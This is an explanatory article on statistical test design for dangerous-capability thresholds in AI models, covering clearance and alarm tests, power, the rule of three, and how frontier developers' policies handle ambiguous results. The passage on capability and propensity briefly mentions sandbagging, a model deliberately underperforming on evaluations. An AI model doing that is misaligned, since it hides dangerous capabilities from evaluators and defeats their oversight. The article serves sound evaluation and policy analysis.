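# Statistical test design for dangerous-capability thresholds

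## Capability thresholds and the parts of a statistical test

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's own policy, or a regulator's rule, requires stronger safeguards or some other action. The relevant abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, could contribute to very severe harm. Evaluators give a model tasks from the relevant field and count how often it succeeds, and someone then has to decide from the count whether the model has crossed the threshold. The count is usually small, and it changes when the evaluators run the same model again. The developer may therefore release a model that needed stronger safeguards, or burden a harmless model with safeguards it did not need. Statistical test design deals with how often each mistake occurs under a given decision rule, and with how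 to choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the rule.

### From a phrase to a number

Developers write most of these thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical, and ties each to operational commitments. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's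 *Path to Astra* explains this as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

Two competent evaluators could watch the same model and disagree about whether its help was significant, or whether the systems were many and well protected. More trials would not settle that disagreement. Anthropic's policy acknowledges part of the problem by stating that the company cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That leaves room for expert judgement, which may well be sensible while the science is immature, but it also means nobody can work out beforehand how likely the evaluation is to miss a model that has passed the threshold.

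Turning the phrase into a quantity requires several choices. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model removes. Evaluators then need a task to represent the bottleneck, a scoring rule, a testing procedure (which tools, how much time) and a cut-off. For a cyber threshold, the task might be to obtain administrator access to a replica of a company network within eight hours, and the cut-off might be success on one attempt in ten. Experts can dispute each of these choices, so *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats validity, or whether an evaluation measures the capability it claims to measure, as a key consideration. A statistical test can control the error in estimating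 how often a model breaks into the replica, but it doesn't measure whether the replica resembles a real network.

A policy can also state its threshold as a number from the start. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). A developer can compute perplexity over a large body of text, so chance affects the result much less than it does in 50 attempts at a hard task. But perplexity is less closely linked to the harms that policies address than success at a realistic task is. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks and that developers measure it on different datasets.

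### Why repeated trials disagree

A trial is one scored attempt by the model at one task. The success rate, p, is the probability that the model succeeds on a trial under the stated testing procedure. Evaluators observe only a count, such as 3 successes in 50 trials, and infer p from it.

Counts vary partly because a language model normally picks each next fragment of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can produce different answers. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further sources, among them ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors and delays in outside services. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation on 500 software-repair problems. They ran twelve configurations of coding agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in all.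 The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the configuration. Setting the model to choose the most probable fragment every time did not remove the variation, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests still change the output. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

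Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in office software, one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on the same expense-reimbursement task in different runs. Yes-or-no verdicts can vary too. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that an agent in the same configuration can clear a fixed hurdle in one run and miss it in another.

Some of this spread is due to chance and would remain even in a perfectly run evaluation. A model with p = 0.10 produces 5 successes in 50 trials on average. In about 91% of repetitions, the count is from 2 to 8, an observed rate of 4% to 16%.

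A test must also specify which tasks p refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this with a model that separates variation between questions from variation within a question. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider population is larger because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. A capability threshold nearly always concerns the wider population, since attackers are not limited to the tasks the evaluators chose.

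### A clearance test on 50 trials

Evaluators use a statistical test to choose between a null hypothesis and an alternative hypothesis. They keep the null unless the data would be improbable enough if it were true, in which case they reject it and accept the alternative. For example, evaluators might set a threshold of p = 0.10 and run 50 independent trials. Trials are independent if, for a model with a given p, knowing one result doesn't help predict another. This holds if the model attempts a single task 50 times, starting fresh each time, or if it makes one attempt at each of 50 tasks drawn at random from a large pool.

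In a clearance test, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold (p ≥ 0.10), and the alternative is that it is below (p < 0.10). Few successes are evidence against the null hypothesis, so the rule is to clear the model if the number of successes is small enough. An alarm test swaps the two hypotheses.

A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means clearing a model that is at or above the threshold. A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, which here means not clearing a model that is below the threshold. The size of a test, α, is its highest possible probability of a type I error, and a test at the 5% level has a size of at most 0.05. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. It depends on the model's true success rate, and at any given rate below the threshold it equals one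 minus the probability of a type II error.

To find the rule, one needs the probability of each count. The chance of exactly k successes in 50 trials is the number of ways to pick the k successful trials, multiplied by p for every success and by 1 − p for every failure:

P(k successes) = C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

For a model exactly at the threshold, p = 0.10, this gives:

- no successes: 0.90⁵⁰ = 0.0052
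- one success: 50 × 0.10 × 0.90⁴⁹ = 0.0286
- two successes: 1,225 × 0.10² × 0.90⁴⁸ = 0.0779

Clearing the model on 0 or 1 successes therefore produces a false clearance with probability 0.0052 + 0.0286 = 0.034. Also accepting 2 successes would raise the probability to 0.112, well above the 5% limit. Because counts are whole numbers, there is no rule between these two, so the test at the 5% level clears the model on 0 or 1 successes and has size 0.034.

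The same sum gives the power at rates below the threshold. At p = 0.02 it is 0.98⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ = 0.364 + 0.372, or 0.74. At p = 0.05 it is 0.077 + 0.202, or 0.28. A model that succeeds at half the threshold rate therefore fails the clearance test 72% of the time, so failing the test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

The chance that a cleared model is at or over the threshold depends partly on which models are tested. People often mistake the size for this chance. Suppose half the tested models are at the threshold, with p = 0.10, and half have p = 0.05. The test clears 3.4% of the first group and 28% of the second, so about 11% of all cleared models are at the threshold, roughly three times the size of 3.4%.

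### The power function

Evaluators do not know the true success rate, so a power figure at one or two convenient rates says little about a test. The power function gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis at every possible rate, from 0 to 1. For the 50-trial clearance test it is

β(p) = (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

and these are some points along the curve:

| True success rate p | No successes | Exactly one | Probability of clearance β(p) |
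|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.306 | 0.911 |
| 0.02 | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.736 |
| 0.03 | 0.218 | 0.337 | 0.555 |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.202 | 0.279 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The probability of clearance falls from 1 at p = 0, for a model that never succeeds, to 0 at p = 1. The curve is steepest near p = 0.02, where one additional percentage point in the success rate lowers the probability of clearance by about 18 points, and it is almost flat by p = 0.15. Its slope, −2,450p(1 − p)⁴⁸, is never positive, so among all rates at or above the threshold, the probability of clearance is highest at exactly 0.10. The calculation at that single point was therefore enough to establish the size.

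A perfect test would have a power function equal to 1 below the threshold and 0 at or above it. No finite number of trials achieves this, because β(p) is continuous. A model at p = 0.099 has almost the same chance of clearance as one at 0.10 under any decision rule. A lottery that ignores the trials and clears one model in twenty at random has size 0.05 and power 0.05 at every rate, a level of power that *A Flexible Framework for Hypothesis Testing in High-dimensions* (2017) treats as trivial. The 50-trial test is far better than the lottery at p = 0.02 but slightly worse for a model just under the threshold.

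### Ability and the response curve

A single success rate can hide large differences between tasks. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. If every problem had that success rate, the agent would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. Some problems were evidently easy for this agent and others nearly impossible, so the 34.4% depends on the mix of problems.

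Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, handles such differences by separating the test-taker from the task. Ability, θ, is an unobserved number for how capable the model is, which evaluators infer from its results on tasks of known difficulty. The response curve is the function that gives the probability of success on a task at each level of ability. The usual choice is the two-parameter logistic curve:

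P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the task's difficulty, the ability at which the model succeeds half the time, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability rises around that point. For a task with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047 at θ = −1, 1/(1 + e¹·⁵) = 0.18 at θ = 0, and 0.50 at θ = 1.

For this one task, a threshold on p and a threshold on θ are interchangeable because p always rises with θ. A success rate of 0.10 corresponds to θ = 1 − ln(9)/1.5, or about −0.46. On a harder task with b = 2 and the same discrimination, the same success rate corresponds to θ = 0.54. A developer who replaces old tasks with harder ones and keeps the 10% cut-off has therefore raised the threshold on θ, perhaps without noticing. A threshold set at θ = 0 stays fixed when the tasks change, but the matching success rate is 0.50 on a task with b =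 0, 0.18 with b = 1, and 0.047 with b = 2.

This stability depends on good estimates of a and b, which usually come from the results of many other models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the curve to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, where a higher θ means safer or more truthful answers. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so treating all questions as equally informative would have been a poor approximation. The estimates were also fragile. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half of the models retained only 28% of that discrimination in the other half, or 68% after a statistical correction. The scale also has no natural unit of danger, so someone still has to decide which value of θ should trigger safeguards.

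Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build a model of threshold monitoring around an unobserved level of this kind. They assume that an AI system always fails tests above its true level of danger, and they estimate that level by the highest one it passes. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with rate k, the probability of detecting a crossing is 1 − exp(−kd), where d is how far the system has gone past the threshold. With k = 1, this probability is 0.39 at half a unit past the threshold and 0.86 at two units. The formula is the power function, over ability, of a test for crossings. Assuming that a system always fails tests above its true level rules out false alarms, which seems optimistic where a model can guess an answer or a grader can make a mistake.

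### Capability and propensity

A model succeeds on a trial only if it can do the task and does it when asked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The weapons and cyber thresholds above concern capability. A refusal offers limited reassurance for these thresholds, because a malicious user may find a way around it.

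Capabilities and propensities also call for different response curves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that more capability consistently improves performance, whereas either too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth the most on average, and a reckless system and an overcautious one will both miss it. The paper therefore multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve. One success rate can then correspond to two quite different levels of the propensity, so a cut-off on p no longer translates into a cut-off on θ.

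In a test against a capability threshold, the practical danger is that a model's propensities, such as refusing requests, lower its count of successes. Suppose a model would succeed on 20% of its attempts, twice the threshold rate, but refuses four requests in five. Its success rate under the test is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the 50-trial test clears it 40% of the time. If the same model attempted every task, the test would clear it about 0.02% of the time. The binomial arithmetic is right in both cases, but with refusals p no longer measures what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as good practice to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusals or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Evaluators try to close the gap between measured performance and ability through elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and effort they use to bring out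 what a model can do.

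## Which hypothesis has to be disproved

The 50-trial clearance test assumes that the model is at or above the threshold, and the model stays restricted unless the data refute that assumption. Evaluators could also assume that the model is below the threshold. The choice determines what happens to every model with ambiguous results, which with 50 trials includes most models near the threshold.

### Two tests on the same data

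The null hypothesis of an alarm test is that the model is at or below the threshold, here p ≤ 0.10, and many successes are evidence against it. A model exactly at the threshold produces 9 or more successes in 50 trials with probability 0.058, slightly too often for a test at the 5% level, and 10 or more with probability 0.025. The test therefore raises the alarm at 10 or more successes and has size 0.025. For a model with p = 0.20, twice the threshold rate, the test has power 0.56, so it misses such a model 44% of the time.

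Evaluators can apply both tests to the same 50 trials. The clearance test clears the model on 0 or 1 successes, the alarm test raises the alarm on 10 or more, and neither test rejects its null hypothesis on 2 to 9. Suppose the model succeeds 5 times. A model at the threshold produces 5 or more successes with probability 0.57 and 5 or fewer with probability 0.62, so this count would not be unusual for such a model. At the 5% level, the count is compatible with true success rates from about 4% to 20%. An evaluator who ran only the alarm test could correctly report no significant evidence that the model is above the threshold, and one who ran only the clearance test could correctly report no significant evidence that it is below.

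How often each outcome occurs depends on the true success rate:

| True success rate p | Cleared (0–1) | Inconclusive (2–9) | Alarm (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.736 | 0.264 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.279 | 0.720 | 0.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.942 | 0.025 |
| 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.788 | 0.209 |
| 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 0.30 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.960 |

A policy needs a rule for inconclusive results, and the choice of null hypothesis sets one even if nobody intended it to. With the same tasks, trials and 5% significance level, a model with p = 0.15 goes unrestricted 79% of the time if the developer restricts models only after an alarm, but only 0.3% of the time if the developer releases models only after a clearance.

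### What an alarm test shows when it finds nothing

"No significant evidence of the capability" can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the test was too weak to find it. A developer who runs 10 trials instead of 50 needs 4 successes for the evidence to be significant at the 5% level. If the model succeeds at twice the threshold rate, the developer can still truthfully report no significant evidence 88% of the time after 10 trials, and 44% of the time after 50.

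An alarm test thus rewards a developer for testing little. Deadlines and the cost of trials push in the same direction, so this can happen without bad faith. Under a clearance test, a developer whose model is harmless gains by running more trials, because it needs them to show that the model is harmless. Ten trials cannot clear any model at the 5% level, since a model at the threshold has a 35% chance of failing all ten.

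The lack of an alarm can still be good evidence that a model doesn't have the dangerous capability if the test had high power. For example, the test might have raised the alarm for 99% of models that do have it. But readers need to know the power to judge this, and a statement that the result was not significant doesn't include it.

### Non-inferiority trials in medicine

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants approval for a drug that is cheaper or gentler than the standard one but probably no more effective. In an ordinary trial, the null hypothesis is that the two drugs work equally well. Failing to reject it proves little, because a small enough trial would do so for almost any pair of drugs. In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least a stated margin, and the company has to disprove that.

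Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients in a trial, the new one cures 78%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. With 300 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.5 points worse to 4.5 points better. The new drug passes because the interval excludes a 10-point deficit. With 50 patients in each group and the same cure rates, the interval runs from 18 points worse to 14 points better, so the drug fails. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either trial.

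Equivalence trials must show that a new drug is neither much weaker nor much stronger than the existing one. They suit copies of existing medicines, where too strong an effect is also a problem. Capability thresholds need only a one-sided test, since a model far below the threshold poses no problem for the policy.

Researchers fix the margin before the trial. Otherwise the company with 50 patients per group could look at its interval, declare a margin of 20 points and pass. Researchers also have to justify the margin's size, usually from how much benefit patients could acceptably lose and how much better the standard drug works than no treatment. A margin larger than the standard drug's entire benefit would let a useless drug pass.

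In a capability test, the margin is the distance between the level at which serious harm becomes plausible and the cut-off that evaluators use. If evaluators think attackers with better tools could get a 20% success rate from a model that scores 10% in the laboratory, they might set the cut-off at 10%. Choosing that cut-off after seeing the score would have the same flaw as choosing the 20-point margin after the trial.

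In a non-inferiority trial, the company benefits if many patients in both groups skip their pills, because the two drugs then look alike. Poor elicitation similarly helps a developer in a clearance test, because it lowers the number of successes. Putting the burden of proof on the developer removes the incentive to run too few trials, but it leaves an incentive to run them badly. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that their procedure would have brought out the capability if the model had it.

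### Should the developer have to prove absence?

The case for clearance tests starts from the premise that a wrongful release does more harm than a wrongful restriction. Restricting a harmless model loses the developer revenue and inconveniences users until further testing corrects the mistake, but releasing a dangerous one may contribute to mass deaths, and nobody can recall the model if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it up). If a wrongful release does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, restricting the model does less expected harm whenever the probability that it has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. People will dispute the figure of 50, and the premise is weaker for thresholds that developers deliberately set well below the level of real danger, since a developer who misses one of those still has time to correct the mistake.

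Part of the argument is that the developer controls the evidence. It chooses the tasks, the number of trials, the tools the model gets and the versions it tests. Outsiders usually have less access and less time. According to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe the model for biological risks. If ambiguous results lead to release, the developer benefits from ambiguity it could have reduced, whereas under a clearance test those results count against it.

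Together these premises support making the developer disprove danger. They don't establish how small the chance of a false clearance should be, or that the developer must run the tests itself. An independent laboratory could run them at the developer's expense.

One objection is that this restricts many harmless models. A model at half the threshold rate fails the 50-trial clearance test 72% of the time. Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes loosening a safeguard used on an earlier model so that all users can search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders. The company still blocks such searches in compiled programs, a technique that attackers use more often. The example suggests that developers can partly address the objection by narrowing safeguards that turn out to be too broad. They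 can also run more trials, which makes needless restriction less likely without making a false clearance more likely. The public has no comparable remedy under an alarm test, because the developer decides how many trials to run.

Rare successes are harder to rule out. Suppose a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would be intolerable because thousands of people might try. Showing at the 5% level that a model's rate is lower would take about 3,000 trials without a single success, and no developer will run that many if each takes hours and needs an expert to grade it. Evaluators therefore usually test a necessary step instead of the whole attack. A model that cannot complete a step required by every route to the harm cannot complete any of the routes, and evaluators can set a much higher threshold rate for one step, so they need fewer trials. Once models succeed at the step, however, the test can no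 longer rule out the harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) raises a different objection, which concerns who else bears the burden. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic therefore recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but it does not commit to meeting that standard regardless of what competitors do. The objection counts against placing the burden on a single company but is compatible with placing it on all of them. Anthropic also suggests that third parties should decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are adequate.

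### Anthropic's rule-out tests

Anthropic's policy has long had the form of a clearance test. An earlier version let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't state how far that was. The original 2023 policy required evaluations chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold. The October 2024 revision replaced both with an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, its most accurate tests changed often, and the science could not support a precise buffer.

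A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that employees would now design the evaluations as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. Anthropic has explained why the tasks have to change from model to model, but this answers only part of the objection. A company can still write down the cut-off and the acceptable error rates shortly before each evaluation, and Anthropic has done something similar for individual trials.

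In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic divides its evaluations into rule-outs, which are meant to establish that a model is below a threshold, and rule-ins, which are meant to identify a model that has crossed it. These correspond to clearance and alarm tests, although their cut-offs are scores with no size or power attached. Most of the evaluations are rule-outs. A model that exceeds the cut-off on a rule-out has not necessarily crossed the threshold, but Anthropic can no longer use that evaluation to show that it hasn't. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide based on all the evidence.

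One pair of virology tasks has an inconclusive zone. A score below 50% rules out the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern for biological weapons, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 90%, each the best of five runs. Keeping only the highest count from five runs of the 50-trial test would raise the chance of a false alarm for a model at the threshold from 2.5% to about 12%. The chance of a false clearance would fall almost to zero, but a model with p = 0.02 would be cleared in only 22% of cases instead of 74%. Taking the best run therefore suits a rule-out test, where caution is the aim, better than a rule-in test.

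Ruling out capabilities became harder when models began to reach the cut-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers two higher thresholds: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and substantially helping a state's weapons programme. The model roughly reached the benchmark cut-offs for ruling out the research threshold. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the researcher's job, and conceded that confidently ruling out both thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

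By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests of research ability, and Anthropic no longer used them to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it relied mainly on another survey, in which none of 16 employees believed that three months of improvements to the model's software tools could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Some respondents thought it might already be close with powerful enough tools. In one automated evaluation, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set.

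Sixteen opinions about one model are much weaker evidence than sixteen independent trials. The respondents work for the same company and have seen the model in similar settings, so if its best performance requires tools that nobody has built yet, they may all miss it. The survey also needs a cut-off. If a majority of no answers were enough to clear the model, it would be cleared even when a quarter of respondents thought it could do the job. That much disagreement would be substantial evidence that it had crossed the threshold.

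On biology, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out cut-offs on all six short computational tasks in a set. The company turned to expert probing and to trials in which people worked with the model's help. For one trial, Anthropic had preregistered that it would need to see a significant difference between assisted and unassisted participants, with at least some participants fully succeeding. With only twenty participants, this alarm test puts much of the burden of proof on showing that the capability exists.

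Anthropic also changed a cut-off between rounds of another trial, which counts critical failures in laboratory protocols that experts write with the model's help. Fewer failures mean a more capable model. The company had earlier registered an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important warning sign, and it lowered this to 1.8, which makes the capability easier to rule out. Either cut-off would have given the same verdict, since the averages were 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. But the change widened a fairly narrow gap for Opus 4.5 from 1.1 failures to 3.8. Anthropic's reason was that the new figure better represents the obstacles users meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory. That may well be right, but researchers running a non-inferiority trial would not be allowed to revise the margin after seeing earlier results come close to it.

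Critics of these cards say they give little reasoning to connect the evidence to the verdicts and state no threshold for cyber attacks. At least one critic still thought the verdicts were probably correct, partly because earlier models had improved gradually. Anthropic acknowledges that the biological rule-out for Opus 4.6 is less clear than it would like, and that its policy defines no formal threshold for cyber risk. Without a threshold, a statistical test of cyber risk has no hypothesis to reject.

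### From thresholds to arguments about risk

Anthropic said that ruling out the research threshold required more subjective assessments than it liked, so it first responded by acting as if the threshold might already have been reached. It committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is one of the duties that apply once the threshold is crossed. A clearance test calls for the same response when the result is inconclusive. Anthropic's approach was practical because the other duty, a stronger level of security, was already in force.

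When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not support a strong argument that the risk was high either. A long laboratory study had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company adopted the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

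Both reactions make sense, and they correspond to different null hypotheses. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own model because it had failed to show that the model was safe. A government that needs grounds for imposing costs on an entire industry may want an alarm test, which requires evidence that a model is dangerous, and the same data do not provide enough. More evidence helps only if it is strong enough to make the result conclusive.

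The new policy still lists capability thresholds, but it no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each higher level. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on overall risk that covers capabilities, likely attackers and safeguards. This replaces a yes-or-no verdict with an argument, which can represent uncertainty better but makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has failed the test. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

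The thresholds have continued to change. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research to clarify that a model does not cross it if overall progress in AI stays constant, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration, but the company admits it has struggled to turn this into a workable criterion. Although a revision can improve a threshold, evaluators cannot use results gathered under the old definition to tell whether a model has crossed the new one.

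### The CB-1 and CB-2 judgements

Anthropic handles doubt in both ways in its current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known types of weapon and people with basic technical training. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. Anthropic still applies the matching safeguards to Opus 5 because it is more capable than models the company had already "conservatively treated" as passing. Anthropic adds that the exact answer matters less once those safeguards are in place.

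CB-2 concerns new types of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, concludes that the model does not cross CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also states that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded CB-2 two weeks earlier, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. The previous wording referred to helping such attackers make or obtain and deploy weapons, which seems easier to satisfy than replacing a leading specialist.

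So doubt about CB-1 counts as a crossing, while considerable doubt about CB-2 still leads to a verdict of "not crossed". The CB-2 verdict seems to be experts' best estimate rather than the result of a clearance test. The difference matters less in practice than the wording suggests, because the generally available Fable 5 has additional safeguards for biology and only selected partners can use Mythos 5.

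Anthropic assessed Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5, which it had judged not to have crossed CB-2. Opus 5 performed about as well on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some, but other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was the stronger model, so the company concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2 either. Any weakness in the earlier verdict carries over to the new one. Medical statisticians call a related problem biocreep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. A series of models, each only a little more capable than one already judged safe, could pass a threshold in the same way. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in the Opus 4.6 card and, because of it, declined to use one set of biology questions as strong evidence for a rule-out.

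### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI treated doubt about its model Astra more like a failed clearance. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. It designated the model Critical on 1 September. A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because its tests are too few or too easy, even when the model is far below the threshold, so "cannot rule out" is easy to misread as a finding that the capability is there. The phrase is useful because it lets a developer act before it has positive evidence, but readers can't learn anything about the model from it unless they know how good the tests were.

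Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber level but not the level itself. An alert set at a low number of successes can protect against missed crossings about as well as a clearance test. In the 50-trial example, an alert at 3 or more successes would catch 89% of models with a true success rate at the 10% threshold. It would also go off for 46% of models with half that rate, which is tolerable if an alert leads to closer testing but much less so if it leads straight to restrictions.

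The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to the language of statistics. It lists using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power among the ways to show that an evaluation's results are sound, and it calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. It does not set a significance level or a minimum power, or specify which hypothesis the developer has to disprove. A developer could therefore use an alarm test with ten trials, but if it published the test's power, readers would see that the test had a 12% chance of detecting a model at twice the threshold rate.

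## Power and what a run without successes shows

The clearance test that needs the fewest trials clears a model only if the model fails every trial. Developers often cite such a result as evidence that a model lacks a capability. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the number of trials, and evaluators can calculate it before they start.

### How many clean trials clear a threshold

A model with success rate p fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the 50-trial test, a false clearance is most likely for a model exactly at the threshold p₀, so the size is (1 − p₀)ⁿ and a test at the 5% level needs

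(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p₀)

For p₀ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.1054 = 28.4, so evaluators need 29 clean trials. They need 299 for a threshold of 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the same figures. Accepting a lower confidence level reduces the number of trials only modestly. For a threshold of 0.05, *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of trained control software, needs about 45 clean trials at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

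A threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials. For small p₀, ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀, and −ln(0.05) is very close to 3, so the number of trials needed, n, is roughly 3/p₀. Equivalently, after n trials without a success, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when a report mentions no complications. They recommended it for n above 30. With 10 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

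The exact figure is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the success rate at which the probability of seeing no more successes than were observed is exactly 5%. After n trials without a success, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.8% for 29 trials and 5.8% for 50. With one success in 50 trials the bound is 9.1%, and with two it is 12.1%. A model passes a clearance test at the 5% level when this bound is at or below the threshold, so a model can pass the 50-trial test with one success but not with two. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) describes the same correspondence between test and bound for runs without successes.

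People sometimes mistake the bound for an estimate of the success rate. A model that fails all 50 trials may have a true success rate of 5% or zero, and the bound is 5.8% either way. The same problem arises in drug regulation, where guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

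### The cost of requiring no successes

Many harmless models fail a test that allows no successes. A model with p = 0.02, a fifth of the threshold rate, gets through 29 trials without a success only 56% of the time (0.98²⁹ = 0.557). With p = 0.05, it does so 23% of the time. Running more trials under the same rule makes things worse, because each one is another chance to succeed: over 50 trials, the model with p = 0.02 stays clean only 36% of the time. More trials help a harmless model only if the rule also allows some successes. These are the shortest tests at the 5% level for a threshold of 0.10 with four different allowances:

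| Trials | Successes allowed | Power at p = 0.02 | Power at p = 0.05 |
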